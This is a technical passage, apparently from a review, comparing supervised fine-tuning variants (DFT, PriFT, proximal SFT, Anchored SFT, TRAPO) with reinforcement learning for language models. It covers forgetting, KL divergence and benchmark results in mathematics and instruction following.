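Other results at low temperatures are also modest. At temperature 0.7, Ming and colleagues' method beat SFT in mathematics by 1.2 to 2.9 points on four models and by 8.6 on a fifth. In Wang and colleagues' programming tests, where the model always chose its most probable token, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged 51.8% before training, 43.9% after SFT and 42.2% after DFT.

To settle the question, someone would need to train a model both ways on the same data and test each version at a range of temperatures.

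### What the base model already knows

DFT reinforces a model's existing predictions, which helps only if they are mostly right. When Wu and colleagues trained a model on Natural Questions, a collection of factual questions from real users, its score rose from 31.24% to 36.62% with SFT but fell to 30.14% with DFT.

In a simple calculation, DFT learns unlikely tokens much more slowly than SFT. Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens, and every demonstration shows the one that starts with a low probability. If training adjusts the two logits directly in small steps, raising that token's probability from 1% to 50% takes about 19 times as many steps with DFT as with SFT. Starting from 0.1%, it takes about 130 times as many.

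Li and colleagues tested this dependence on prior knowledge in several subjects. They used a loss of $-p$, which has the same gradient as DFT. They measured a model's prior knowledge as the average probability it gave to the demonstrated tokens before training. The puzzles in the table involve words drawn in large letters made of keyboard characters.

| Subject and model | Average probability before training | SFT score | Score with the DFT gradient |
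|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 22.7 | 36.5 |
| Medicine, LLaMA-3.1-8B | about 0.50 | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Letter puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | about 0.01 | 35.2 | 0.0 |

The pattern held for other models in mathematics and medicine. On the letter puzzles, three other models solved at most 1.3% even with SFT, so the large gap there comes from a single model. SFT also did better at training models to follow instructions in languages with little training data. In mathematics, the advantage of the DFT gradient grew with the size of the Qwen2.5 model, from 3 to 32 billion parameters.

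The average probability is therefore an easily computed guide to which loss to use, though Li and colleagues warn that it can mislead when a model is confidently wrong.

### Ignoring very unlikely tokens

DFT's exact weights may not be necessary. Li and colleagues also trained with the ordinary SFT loss but skipped every token with a probability below 0.2. This scored within 1.7 points of the DFT gradient on the four models they tested in mathematics, and beat it on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 38.2% to 36.5%.

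They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on only the most probable 10% of tokens. This worked better than SFT on all tokens with each of the three losses they tried. The model could already predict almost all of these tokens, so the gain can hardly come from learning new mathematics. More likely, light training helps the model use what it already knows, while training it to copy improbable tokens does damage.

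Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tokens Should SFT Actually Learn?*, propose reducing the weight of very easy tokens as well as very hard ones. Their method, TrimSFT, uses the gap $\Delta$ between the demonstrated token's logit and that of its strongest competitor. The token's weight is

$$w = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{(\Delta - m)^2}{2\tau^2}\Big)$$

with $m = 1.5$ and $\tau = 0.8$ in the main experiments. If only two tokens are plausible, the weight is highest when the demonstrated one has a probability of 82%. It falls to 0.17 at a probability of 50% and to less than 0.001 at 99% or 10%.

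TrimSFT had a higher average than DFT on five of six models, but never by more than 2.5 points. Jia and colleagues also tested each half of the method separately on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. With $m = 1$ and $\tau = 1$, the score on 500 competition problems was 62.8% when they reduced the weight of both hard and easy tokens, 66.0% when they reduced only the hard ones and 28.8% when they reduced only the easy ones. Most of the benefit comes from giving less weight to hard tokens. Also reducing the weight of easy tokens seemed to help on the 2024 AIME, but that test is small.

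Focal loss, a method from image recognition, does the opposite and gives more weight to tokens to which the model assigns low probability. It lowered the same model's average score from 14.6% to 3.3%, while SFT raised it to 15.5%.

### Difficult demonstrations

Whether to avoid difficult demonstrations depends on how many there are. In *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) sorted maths problems by the length of their reference solutions, a rough measure of difficulty. They then used SFT to train two Qwen2.5-Math models on 1,000 to 128,000 problems from each of seven length ranges. For a given number of problems, an intermediate difficulty worked best, and the best difficulty rose as the dataset grew. In another dataset, removing the longest tenth of solutions helped when there was little data and hurt when there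 was a lot.

To find out why, Liu and colleagues generated arithmetic word problems with a controlled number of operations. They first trained the model on problems with two to eight operations, then tested it on problems with up to 20. Further SFT on easy problems improved the model's performance on easy problems but worsened it on harder ones. SFT on too few very hard problems worsened performance at every level of difficulty, although the training loss had stopped falling.

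They explain this with a bound from learning theory. If the loss lies between 0 and $C$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, the average loss on the test satisfies

$$\text{test loss} \;\le\; \text{training loss} + C\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln\frac{1}{\delta} + \frac{5}{2}\ln n + 8}{2n-1}} + C\cdot \mathrm{TV}$$

where $n$ is the number of demonstrations. $P$ and $Q$ are distributions over the model's parameters before and after fine-tuning, so the KL divergence measures how much fine-tuning changes the model. TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the training problems differ from the test problems. Harder demonstrations are closer to a hard test, which reduces TV. They may also require a larger change to the model, which raises the KL divergence, but this matters less as $n$ grows. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't prove that harder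 data requires a larger change.

In a repeat of the word-problem experiment, DFT's results depended less on difficulty than SFT's. DFT did better than SFT when the problems were too hard for the amount of data. But its scores stopped improving sooner, and SFT overtook it once there was enough data. DFT's small updates on unfamiliar tokens would explain both findings, since they limit the damage from a few hard examples but also limit what the model can learn from many.

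### Taking the weights from the original model

DFT calculates its weights from the model being trained, so they change as the model learns. Wang and colleagues found that this weighting reinforces itself. They divided the tokens in 64 held-out demonstrations into five groups according to the original model's probabilities. During DFT, the probabilities of the tokens the original model had favoured rose close to 1, while those of the least favoured fell towards 0. A token that starts with a low probability gets a small weight, so training on it raises its probability only slightly, and that probability may fall as the model changes in other ways.

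This can narrow the range of solutions a model finds. Wang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Math-7B try each problem 16 times and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. The untrained model solved 64.1%, the SFT model 55.5% and the DFT model 53.9%, even though the DFT model had by far the best average score. On Qwen3-8B-Base, DFT solved slightly more than SFT, but still fewer than the untrained model.

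Their remedy, PriFT, takes each token's weight from a frozen copy of the original model. Hu and colleagues show that training then has a fixed target, proportional to $p_{\text{data}}(v)\,p_0(v)$, so the distribution does not keep sharpening. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this change raised the average score from 35.9% to 39.7% and the share of problems solved within 16 attempts from 53.9% to 68.6%. The weights have to come from the original model, because those from a copy already trained on 2,000 examples with DFT gave clearly worse results.

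Hu and colleagues go further and show the frozen copy the correct final answer when it calculates the weights. By Bayes' rule, the weight of a token $y_t$ becomes

$$q_t = p_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \times \frac{p_0(c \mid x, y_{\le t})}{p_0(c \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $c$ is the correct answer. Suppose the original model gives a token a probability of 0.2, and writing that token raises the model's estimate of the chance of reaching the correct answer from 10% to 30%. The weight is then 0.6. An unlikely but useful step can therefore get a large weight, which DFT would not give it. At temperature 0.7, this method scored 42.7% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 38.7% for PriFT and 35.9% for DFT. On Qwen3-8B-Base, it scored slightly below PriFT, although a variant that compares tokens within each solution scored slightly above it.

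The loss of variety also matters if RL follows, because RL can only reinforce solutions that the model sometimes produces. Wang and colleagues applied the same RL method to several fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B-Base. The SFT model improved from 23.2% to 42.7%, while the DFT model improved only from 36.4% to 39.6% and lost its lead. The PriFT model improved from 36.7% to 46.2%. On the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DFT stayed ahead of SFT after RL (35.2% to 32.2%), but PriFT again did best, at 38.6%. Zhu and colleagues' Anchored SFT keeps DFT's changing weights but adds a penalty for moving away from the original model.

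## Limiting how far each update moves the model

A trust region limits how far one round of training can move a model from an earlier version of itself. Proximal SFT (PSFT) applies this limit to training on demonstrations. In the main experiment, PSFT taught a model mathematics almost as well as ordinary SFT and preserved nearly all of the model's ability to follow instructions, much of which ordinary SFT destroyed. But SFT with a lower learning rate also kept most of that ability. Such limits mainly preserve what a model can already do, while new skills come from the demonstrations or from RL.

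### Trust regions in reinforcement learning

Generating attempts is expensive, so RL algorithms often make several updates with each batch. After the first update, the attempts come from a slightly older policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and the algorithm corrects for this with the importance ratio

$$r_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

It then maximises the average of $r_t A_t$, where the advantage $A_t$ measures how much better an action was than the policy's average action in that situation. This average is a reliable estimate of the new policy's improvement only when the new policy is close to the old one. Suppose the old policy took some action twice in a thousand attempts and got lucky both times. A new policy that took it half the time would look excellent, because each lucky result would count 250 times.

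Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), from 2015, therefore maximises the estimate only among policies within a fixed KL divergence of the old one. That constraint is awkward to compute for large networks. PPO, from 2017, replaces it with a limit on each ratio:

$$L^{\text{CLIP}} = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\min\big(r_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(r_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)\big]$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, making a good action more likely stops improving the objective once its probability is 20% above the old value, and making a bad action less likely stops improving it at 20% below. Because the objective takes the minimum, training still raises the probability of a good action that has become less likely by accident.

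### Proximal SFT

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, treat every demonstrated token as a good action with an advantage of 1. PPO's objective then simplifies to the average of $\min(r_t, 1+\epsilon)$ over the demonstrations, and its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{PSFT}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s_t,a_t)\sim D}\big[\, r_t\; \mathbf{1}[r_t \le 1+\epsilon]\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,\big]$$

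Once a token's ratio exceeds $1+\epsilon$, its gradient is zero. At regular intervals, training replaces the old policy with a copy of the current model. Immediately after each replacement, every ratio is 1, so the update is the same as in SFT.

Suppose $\epsilon = 0.28$ and the model gives a demonstrated token a probability of 0.10. In the first round, that probability stops rising near 0.128. The limit rises to 0.164 after the next refresh, then to 0.210, and passes 0.9 only in the ninth round. For a token that starts at 0.001, the limit takes 28 rounds to pass 0.9. DFT also slows the learning of unlikely tokens, but by giving them a small weight, whereas PSFT gives them full weight until they reach the limit for that round.

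In the main experiments, each round split 256 demonstrations into eight groups of 32 and made one update per group. Each demonstration therefore contributed to only one update per round, so a token could hit its limit only if updates on other demonstrations had already raised its probability. This fits Zhu, Xie and colleagues' observation that the tokens hitting the limit were mostly words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which recur throughout long solutions.

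PSFT's limit is looser than a limit on KL divergence. A token with a probability above 0.78 can never reach 1.28 times that value, because the result would exceed 1, so PSFT lets a token's probability rise from 0.8 to 0.99 in one round. With two possible tokens, that rise gives a KL divergence of 0.43 from the old policy, compared with only 0.004 for a rise from 0.10 to the limit of 0.128. PSFT also doesn't limit the total change over many rounds, so a long enough run could end up with the same policy as SFT.

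If PSFT never refreshes the old policy, the model stays near its starting point. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 11.25% before training, 13.02% after PSFT with a fixed old policy, and 19.38% after PSFT with the old policy refreshed every eight updates.

### Mathematics gained and instructions kept

Zhu, Xie and colleagues trained two models on long worked solutions to maths problems and picked each method's best checkpoint by its maths scores. The table gives average percentage scores on six maths tests and on seven other tests. IFEval, which tests instruction following, is one of the seven and also has its own column.

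| Model and training | Mathematics | Seven other tests | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, untrained | 37.98 | 59.85 | 73.94 |
| SFT | 47.99 | 57.90 | 54.42 |
| SFT with a KL penalty | 47.08 | 57.38 | 55.44 |
| PSFT | 46.98 | 61.26 | 73.03 |
| PSFT after an SFT warm-up | 48.17 | 58.53 | 55.07 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, untrained | 20.11 | 52.70 | 78.10 |
| SFT | 36.80 | 50.49 | 33.45 |
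| SFT with a KL penalty | 34.51 | 49.31 | 34.19 |
| PSFT | 35.93 | 59.25 | 69.75 |
| PSFT after an SFT warm-up | 38.36 | 53.48 | 33.08 |

PSFT scored about one point lower than SFT in mathematics on each model, but higher on tests outside mathematics. On Qwen, most of that advantage comes from IFEval. The average of the other six tests was 57.5% before training, 58.5% after SFT and 59.3% after PSFT, so SFT did not damage the model's general knowledge. On Llama, PSFT had a clear advantage even without IFEval, averaging 57.5% on the same six tests, compared with 53.3% for SFT and 48.5% before training.

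Unfinished answers may again account for part of SFT's drop on IFEval, since the researchers allowed 4,096 tokens per answer on this test and 10,240 on the others.

A short warm-up of ordinary SFT before PSFT gave the best maths scores, but the model lost as much instruction-following ability as with SFT alone, and PSFT did not restore what was lost in the warm-up. Adding the plain KL penalty to SFT lowered maths scores slightly and did not protect the model's other abilities.

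PSFT kept its advantage after later RL. After 100 steps of RL on maths problems, the Qwen model that began with PSFT scored 53.31% in mathematics and 64.06% on the other tests, compared with 52.40% and 59.90% for the one that began with SFT. RL left the SFT model's IFEval score almost unchanged, at 53.89%. Zhu, Xie and colleagues attribute PSFT's gains under RL to its higher entropy, which gives RL more varied attempts to learn from.

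Clipping itself seems to matter, since PSFT without it had unstable gradients and fluctuating scores. In robot models, *Preserving Foundational Capabilities in Flow-Matching VLAs through Conservative SFT* (2026) reports that PPO preserved performance on held-out tasks with clipping but badly damaged it without.

### Comparison with other methods

In an appendix, Zhu, Xie and colleagues compare PSFT with iw-SFT, which reweights demonstrations, and with DFT, which rescales tokens. They also test different learning rates. All the models in the table started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions.

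| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | TruthfulQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.25 | 8.75 | 66.10 | 73.94 |
| SFT | 22.08 | 23.02 | 63.14 | 54.42 |
| SFT, a quarter of the learning rate | 21.25 | 22.50 | 66.54 | 68.87 |
| DFT | 10.73 | 10.10 | 54.53 | 47.34 |
| iw-SFT | 17.64 | 20.31 | 63.67 | 43.92 |
| PSFT | 19.38 | 21.98 | 67.16 | 73.03 |
| PSFT, three times the learning rate | 22.50 | 22.92 | 66.63 | 71.32 |

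The model learned almost no mathematics from DFT here, probably because the long solutions contain many tokens to which it assigns low probability. It still lost much of its ability to follow instructions. DFT does not always cause more forgetting than SFT. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that DFT caused slightly less forgetting than the paper's own method on two Qwen models, but only because the models learned less of the target task with DFT.

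iw-SFT did worse than plain SFT on three of the four tests. Its weights grow as a token becomes more likely, so they reinforce change instead of limiting it. The comparison covers a single model and dataset, and it gives no learning rates for DFT or iw-SFT, so better settings might have helped them.

Cutting SFT's learning rate to a quarter of its original value lowered each AIME score by less than one point and recovered about three quarters of the lost instruction following. PSFT still did better on IFEval, but its lead shrank from 19 points to between 2 and 4. In the main experiment, PSFT's learning rate was a twentieth of SFT's, although PSFT made eight times as many updates per pass through the data.

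Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) found the same pattern more widely in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools, a lower learning rate and smaller batches lowered the score on the new task by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 points on a set of older abilities. They argue that researchers should tune each method for both new-task performance and retention before comparing methods.

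Two earlier studies concluded that a low learning rate does not solve the problem. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found that a low rate reduced forgetting, but that SFT then failed to reach the same score on the new task, even with more training. The second, *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026), instead lowers the learning rate only when the loss is high. A batch with four times the loss gets half the learning rate.

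Batch size may explain part of the disagreement. With a fixed number of passes through the data, smaller batches allow more updates, so a model can still learn the task when each update is small. Chen and colleagues had found the worst forgetting when they trained Llama-3.1-8B on general-knowledge questions. Joshi and colleagues repeated that experiment with other settings, and SFT matched RL's gain with almost no forgetting.

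### Does KL divergence predict forgetting?

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proposes that the more a model's answers on the new task differ from the original model's, the more it forgets about other tasks. The paper measures this difference as $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$, averaged over prompts from the new task, where $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\pi$ is the updated one. Calculating it requires no data from the old tasks.

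They tested the rule on a small network that had learned to classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothes. They then trained it further on the digits alone, counting any even digit as correct for an even image and any odd digit as correct for an odd one. Across about 500 runs per method, a curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothes. Measures of how far its weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. In language models with 3 billion parameters, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

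In the digit task, many policies are perfect, but some are much closer to the original model than others. Suppose that, given a 4, the original network assigns 40% probability to "4", 10% to each other even digit, and 20% in total to the odd digits. The closest perfect policy answers "4" half the time and each other even digit 12.5% of the time. SFT on labels drawn from this policy caused less forgetting than RL, while SFT on arbitrary correct labels, such as always answering "0" for even digits, caused more. Forgetting therefore depends on how far the demonstrations are from what the model would already do, not on imitation itself.

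Results from larger models are consistent with this. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that SFT on solutions by Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen3 model. The Qwen3 model's own answers were probably more similar to the demonstrations.

The link between KL divergence and forgetting is weaker in other experiments. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between the two across their models, methods and tasks, so KL divergence accounts for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. In one case, a model trained on a larger model's answers had a higher KL divergence than a copy trained on its own initial answers (48.4 against 39.3), but it lost less of its other abilities (28.9 points against 34.6). *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) describes an RL-trained model that moved further from the original than an SFT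 model did but kept more of its earlier skill.

A high KL divergence is therefore a useful warning of forgetting, but reducing it doesn't guarantee that a model will forget less. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know why changing a model's answers on one task should damage its performance on others. Chen and colleagues found that removing the KL penalty from RL made little difference to forgetting, except when Llama models trained on following instructions.

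### Anchoring DFT to the original model

Anchored SFT adds a KL penalty to the DFT loss, where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the original model:

$$L_{\text{ASFT}} = L_{\text{DFT}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)\big)\big]$$

Zhu, Su and colleagues set the penalty's weight, $\lambda$, to 0.05. The penalty is high when the model gives a low probability to a token that was likely under the original model, which limits DFT's tendency to put all the probability on one token. Suppose 60% of demonstrations use one token and 40% another, and the original model gives each 50%. If training adjusts the two logits directly, SFT ends at 60/40, DFT at 100/0 and Anchored SFT at about 89/11.

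The penalty made a large difference in medicine, where DFT did badly with little data. The table gives LLaMA-2-7B's average score on three medical tests, which was 31.4% before training.

| Training examples | SFT | SFT with a KL penalty | DFT | Anchored SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 33.4 | 31.0 | 29.2 | 42.0 |
| 100,000 | 35.7 | 31.9 | 38.1 | 40.0 |

In mathematics, Anchored SFT and DFT scored about the same with 30,000 examples, and Anchored SFT led by about four points with 100,000.

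The medical gain may not come mainly from new medical knowledge. Anchored SFT did best with the smallest dataset, and ten times as many examples lowered its score. The untrained model was also not far above the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. One explanation is that training helped the model use knowledge it already had, and the penalty kept it from losing that knowledge.

The plain KL penalty again did poorly with SFT. In medicine it left the model almost where it started. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control*, explain that a penalty towards a fixed model keeps pulling against the task, and pulls harder as the model learns. They use a moving target instead. They first train an ordinary SFT model and freeze it. A second copy then starts from the original model, and in each round it learns to match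 a mixture of its own current probabilities and the SFT model's:

$$q^{(t)} = (1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\theta^{(t)}} + \alpha\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$, the copy covers a fifth of the remaining distance in each round and 89% of the total after ten rounds. Wang, Sun and colleagues report that ordinary SFT lost more than 53% of performance on other tasks, while their method lost less than 5% and learned the new tasks nearly as well. Their theory implies that the copy eventually matches the SFT model on the training prompts, so the benefit must come from stopping before then or from how gradual training changes the model's behaviour on other prompts.

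### Combining demonstrations with RL in TRAPO

A limit on SFT updates matters most when a model alternates between imitation and its own attempts. In *Trust-Region Adaptive Policy Optimization*, Su, Guan and colleagues (2025) combine the two on every problem in a method called TRAPO. The model makes eight attempts at each problem, the first four without help. If the average reward so far is too low, it receives the first 20% of an expert solution for the next two attempts, then 50% for the seventh and the whole solution for the eighth. It learns from the expert's part by imitation and from its own part by RL.

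For the imitation step, Su and colleagues cap the weight that SFT gives to unlikely tokens. SFT's gradient for a token with probability $p$ is $\nabla p / p$, and theirs is

$$\frac{\nabla p}{\max(p,\, \alpha)}, \qquad \alpha = 0.1$$

For tokens with a probability of at least 0.1, this method is ordinary SFT. Below 0.1, it is DFT with a weight ten times as large. At a probability of 0.01, the push on the token's logit is 0.99 under SFT, 0.099 under this method and 0.0099 under DFT. Su and colleagues call this a trust region, but the limit depends on how likely a token is now, not on how far the model has moved. The method is therefore closer to DFT than to PPO.

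The cap also changes what the model ends up learning. If experts use three tokens with frequencies of 60%, 35% and 5%, SFT reproduces those frequencies. With the cap, the best solution drops the rarest token and rescales the other two to 63% and 37%. Unlike DFT, it keeps both common tokens.

Su and colleagues tested the parts of TRAPO separately on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. RL alone averaged 50.4% on five maths tests, and adding the expert openings raised this to 52.7%. Also training the model to imitate those openings with the ordinary SFT loss lowered the score to 32.3%, while using the capped loss instead gave 56.6%. SFT followed by RL scored 54.3%. They explain the drop to 32.3% with a simulation in which SFT temporarily gives probability to outputs that neither the expert nor the original model would produce. Ordinary SFT can correct this with more training, but in TRAPO the model immediately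 generates its next attempts while still in this state.

### Preserving abilities or extending them

Of these methods, TRAPO has the best evidence that it adds abilities. Su and colleagues gave models many attempts at each problem in the 2024 AIME and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. With enough attempts, the original model solved more problems than the model trained with RL alone, so RL had mostly made existing solutions more reliable. Models trained with TRAPO or the methods that used SFT kept solving more problems as the number of attempts grew, which suggests that they had learned solutions the original model lacked.

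Those solutions probably came from DeepSeek-R1's demonstrations, since plain SFT showed the same pattern. The cap let the model learn from them without ruining its own attempts. But TRAPO averaged only 28.3% on this test, far below DeepSeek-R1's 79.8%.

PSFT's results also suggest that it mainly preserves what a model can already do. In the main experiment, it averaged slightly below SFT in mathematics unless a warm-up came first, and its largest advantage was in instruction following, which the models could do before training. On a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, it led SFT by less than two points on each AIME but by 38 points on IFEval, an instruction-following test. The exception is Llama on the six other tests, where PSFT gained nine points over the untrained model and SFT gained five. There, limiting the updates seems to have helped the model apply what it learned from mathematics to other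 subjects.

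## What reward and the model's own attempts add

Unlike demonstrations, RL gives a model attempts that no demonstrator made and a signal that shows which attempts succeeded. In Go, these were enough to take a program from random play to a level far above any human. RL has also taught some language models to combine skills in ways they had almost never managed before. But in ordinary mathematics and programming, it often only makes a model more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. If every attempt at a task fails, the model learns nothing from them about how to succeed.

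### From human games to self-play

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, started from behaviour cloning. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained a network that predicted 57% of expert players' moves. They then trained a copy by having it play against earlier versions of itself, with winning as the only reward. The copy won more than 80% of its games against the original network.

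A year later, AlphaGo Zero was trained without human games. According to Google DeepMind (2017), it started from random play, learned only by playing against itself, and beat the version that had defeated Lee 100 games to 0. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) gives ratings of 3,739 for the earlier version and 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero after 40 days of training. On this scale, a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games, and AlphaGo Zero's 1,446-point lead means losing about one game in 4,000.

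These ratings do not compare imitation with RL directly, because the earlier version had also trained by self-play after learning from human games. DeepMind made a more direct comparison by training a network of AlphaGo Zero's design on human games. This network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day. The computer scientist Satinder Singh, in a commentary quoted by Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), concluded that programs based on RL can far outperform those that rely on human expertise.

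AlphaGo Zero nevertheless learned its moves with a cloning loss. In each position, it searched through possible continuations, guided by its network, and the search usually chose a better move than the network's first guess. Training then made the network imitate the search:

$$L = -\sum_a \pi_{\text{search}}(a \mid s)\,\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Suppose the network gives one move a probability of 50% and another 30%, but the search finds that the second usually wins and chooses it 70% of the time. The network learns to give the second move 70%, so the next search starts from a better guess. The network also learns to predict who will win, which helps the search judge positions. The theorem about exact imitators still applies in each round, but the demonstrator, which here is the search, keeps improving. The new information comes from the rules of Go, which determine what each move leads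 to and who has won.

Go suits this method unusually well because even a game between two random players ends with a winner, so a complete beginner gets useful feedback. A language model that produced random tokens would almost never prove a theorem, so it would have almost no successes to learn from. Imitating human text first gives it a reasonable chance of succeeding.

### Copying one's own successes

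A language model can also learn from its own attempts with an ordinary SFT loss. In rejection fine-tuning, a form of the filtering described earlier, the model trains only on its own answers that a checker marks correct. Researchers often use this method to represent imitation in comparisons with RL, but rejection fine-tuning and RL both depend on the checker.

At first, the two methods even push the model in the same direction. Let $J_x$ be the model's chance of solving problem $x$. The average direction that makes its own correct answers more likely is

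$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\;\big|\; y \text{ is correct}\big] = \frac{\nabla_\theta J_x}{J_x}$$

The right side is the policy gradient divided by the success rate. So if the training set has one correct answer per problem, the first step of rejection fine-tuning differs from that of RL only by giving more weight to problems that the model rarely solves.

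After that, rejection fine-tuning usually makes many updates on the same collection of answers, while RL keeps generating new ones from the changed model. Most RL methods also lower the probability of failed attempts, which rejection fine-tuning discards. But both use the same outside information, so this kind of "imitation" is much closer to RL than either is to copying a fixed set of human solutions.

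### When the reward comes from the same data

RL sometimes helps even when the reward appears to contain no new information. To make a language model more helpful, for example, developers often collect pairs of answers and ask people which they prefer. They can train the model directly on these comparisons, or first train a reward model to predict the preferences and then use it for RL. The second method often works better. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, call this odd, because a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it was trained on, and generating more answers doesn't add any human judgments.

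They prove that, under ideal conditions, the two routes end at the same policy. A standard model of preferences says that people prefer answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(y_1) - r(y_2))$, where $r$ is the reward and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability. If RL rewards varied answers as well as good ones, its best policy is

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(y')}}$$

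Direct training treats the policy's own log probability as the reward, so $r(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x)$. Putting this into the formula returns $\pi$. If the reward model and the policy can represent the same functions, and training finds the optimum for each, training a reward model first leads to the same policy as direct training.

Swamy and colleagues tested this in practice by training small language models to summarise text, using the same training comparisons, starting model and optimisation method for both routes. In the RL-like version, the model wrote 25 summaries of each text, the reward model ranked them, and the model learned to prefer the best to the worst. This version won clearly more often when GPT-4o compared its summaries with reference summaries. The gap stayed at about 10 to 12 percentage points as the number of training comparisons changed.

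The researchers tested several explanations for the gap, and none accounted for all of it. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for which the model generated summaries made almost no difference, so the benefit did not come simply from more samples. The gap also remained when the comparisons covered only a narrow range of summaries, so the reward model's advantage did not depend on more varied data.

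Their explanation is that checking an answer is often easier than generating one. They give the example of a maze, where a few successful routes are enough to learn that success means reaching the exit without crossing a wall. Learning the best policy directly requires knowing which way to turn in every part of the maze. In their view, the reward model learns the simpler rule from limited data, and RL adds the computation needed to find behaviour that satisfies it.

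If this explanation is right, RL's advantage should disappear when checking is as hard as generating. Swamy and colleagues first tested this with two-word summaries, which are much easier to generate, and the RL-like version improved the win rate by only about 1%. Then they scored summaries by their word overlap with a human-written reference, so a perfect judge would have to know the reference for every text and could write it out as the summary. RL had no advantage in this test.

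These results are good evidence for the explanation in summarisation, but the experiments used small models on one type of task. The theory also predicts that the gap would disappear with unlimited comparisons, which nobody can test. This puzzle does not arise with a program that runs unit tests or checks a proof, because the program can supply information about new answers that is missing from the demonstrations.

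### Using one's own attempts without an outside reward

Self-distillation separates the benefit of a model's own attempts from that of an outside reward. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues use two versions of the same model. One gets only the problem and writes an answer. The other also gets a demonstration and assigns a probability to each token of that answer. The first version then learns to match those probabilities.

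Ordinary SFT trains the model on the demonstrator's exact words. Self-distillation instead trains it on prefixes it wrote itself, as DAgger does, but the training targets come from a copy of the model with more information, not from a human expert. Shenfeld and colleagues report that models learned new tasks better than with SFT and forgot less. This fits their earlier finding that a model forgets less when its training targets are close to what it would already do.

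The method still gets its new information from the demonstrations. It can only work as well as the model can use a demonstration it is shown, and a mistake in the demonstration may mislead the second version. The method makes imitation more reliable, but gives the model no independent way to find out that a demonstrator was wrong.

### Whether RL goes beyond the base model

Learning from its own attempts might only make a model more likely to do what it could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by comparing models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and image-based problems. They gave each model many attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded.

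The RL-trained models solved more problems than their base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of maths problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems within 128 attempts than its RL-trained version did.

For example, suppose RL raises a model's success rate on one problem from 10% to 60% but lowers it on another from 1% to zero. The average success rate per attempt rises from 5.5% to 30%. But within 256 attempts, the original model will almost certainly solve the first problem and has a 92% chance of solving the second, while the model after RL can solve only the first.

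Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model can already produce the solutions that RL produces. On a competition test, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the RL-trained model could. It also gave high probability to the RL-trained model's answers, although the researchers checked this on only two problems. Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's results in mathematics, so the researchers read its reasoning on some of the hardest problems and usually found at least one valid solution. The pattern was the same in programming, where it is nearly impossible to guess an answer that passes every test.

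A model trained to imitate solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. In this comparison, imitation extended the range of problems a model could solve, while RL did not. But DeepSeek-R1 had itself been trained with RL, so the result does not show that imitation could have produced DeepSeek-R1's abilities in the first place.

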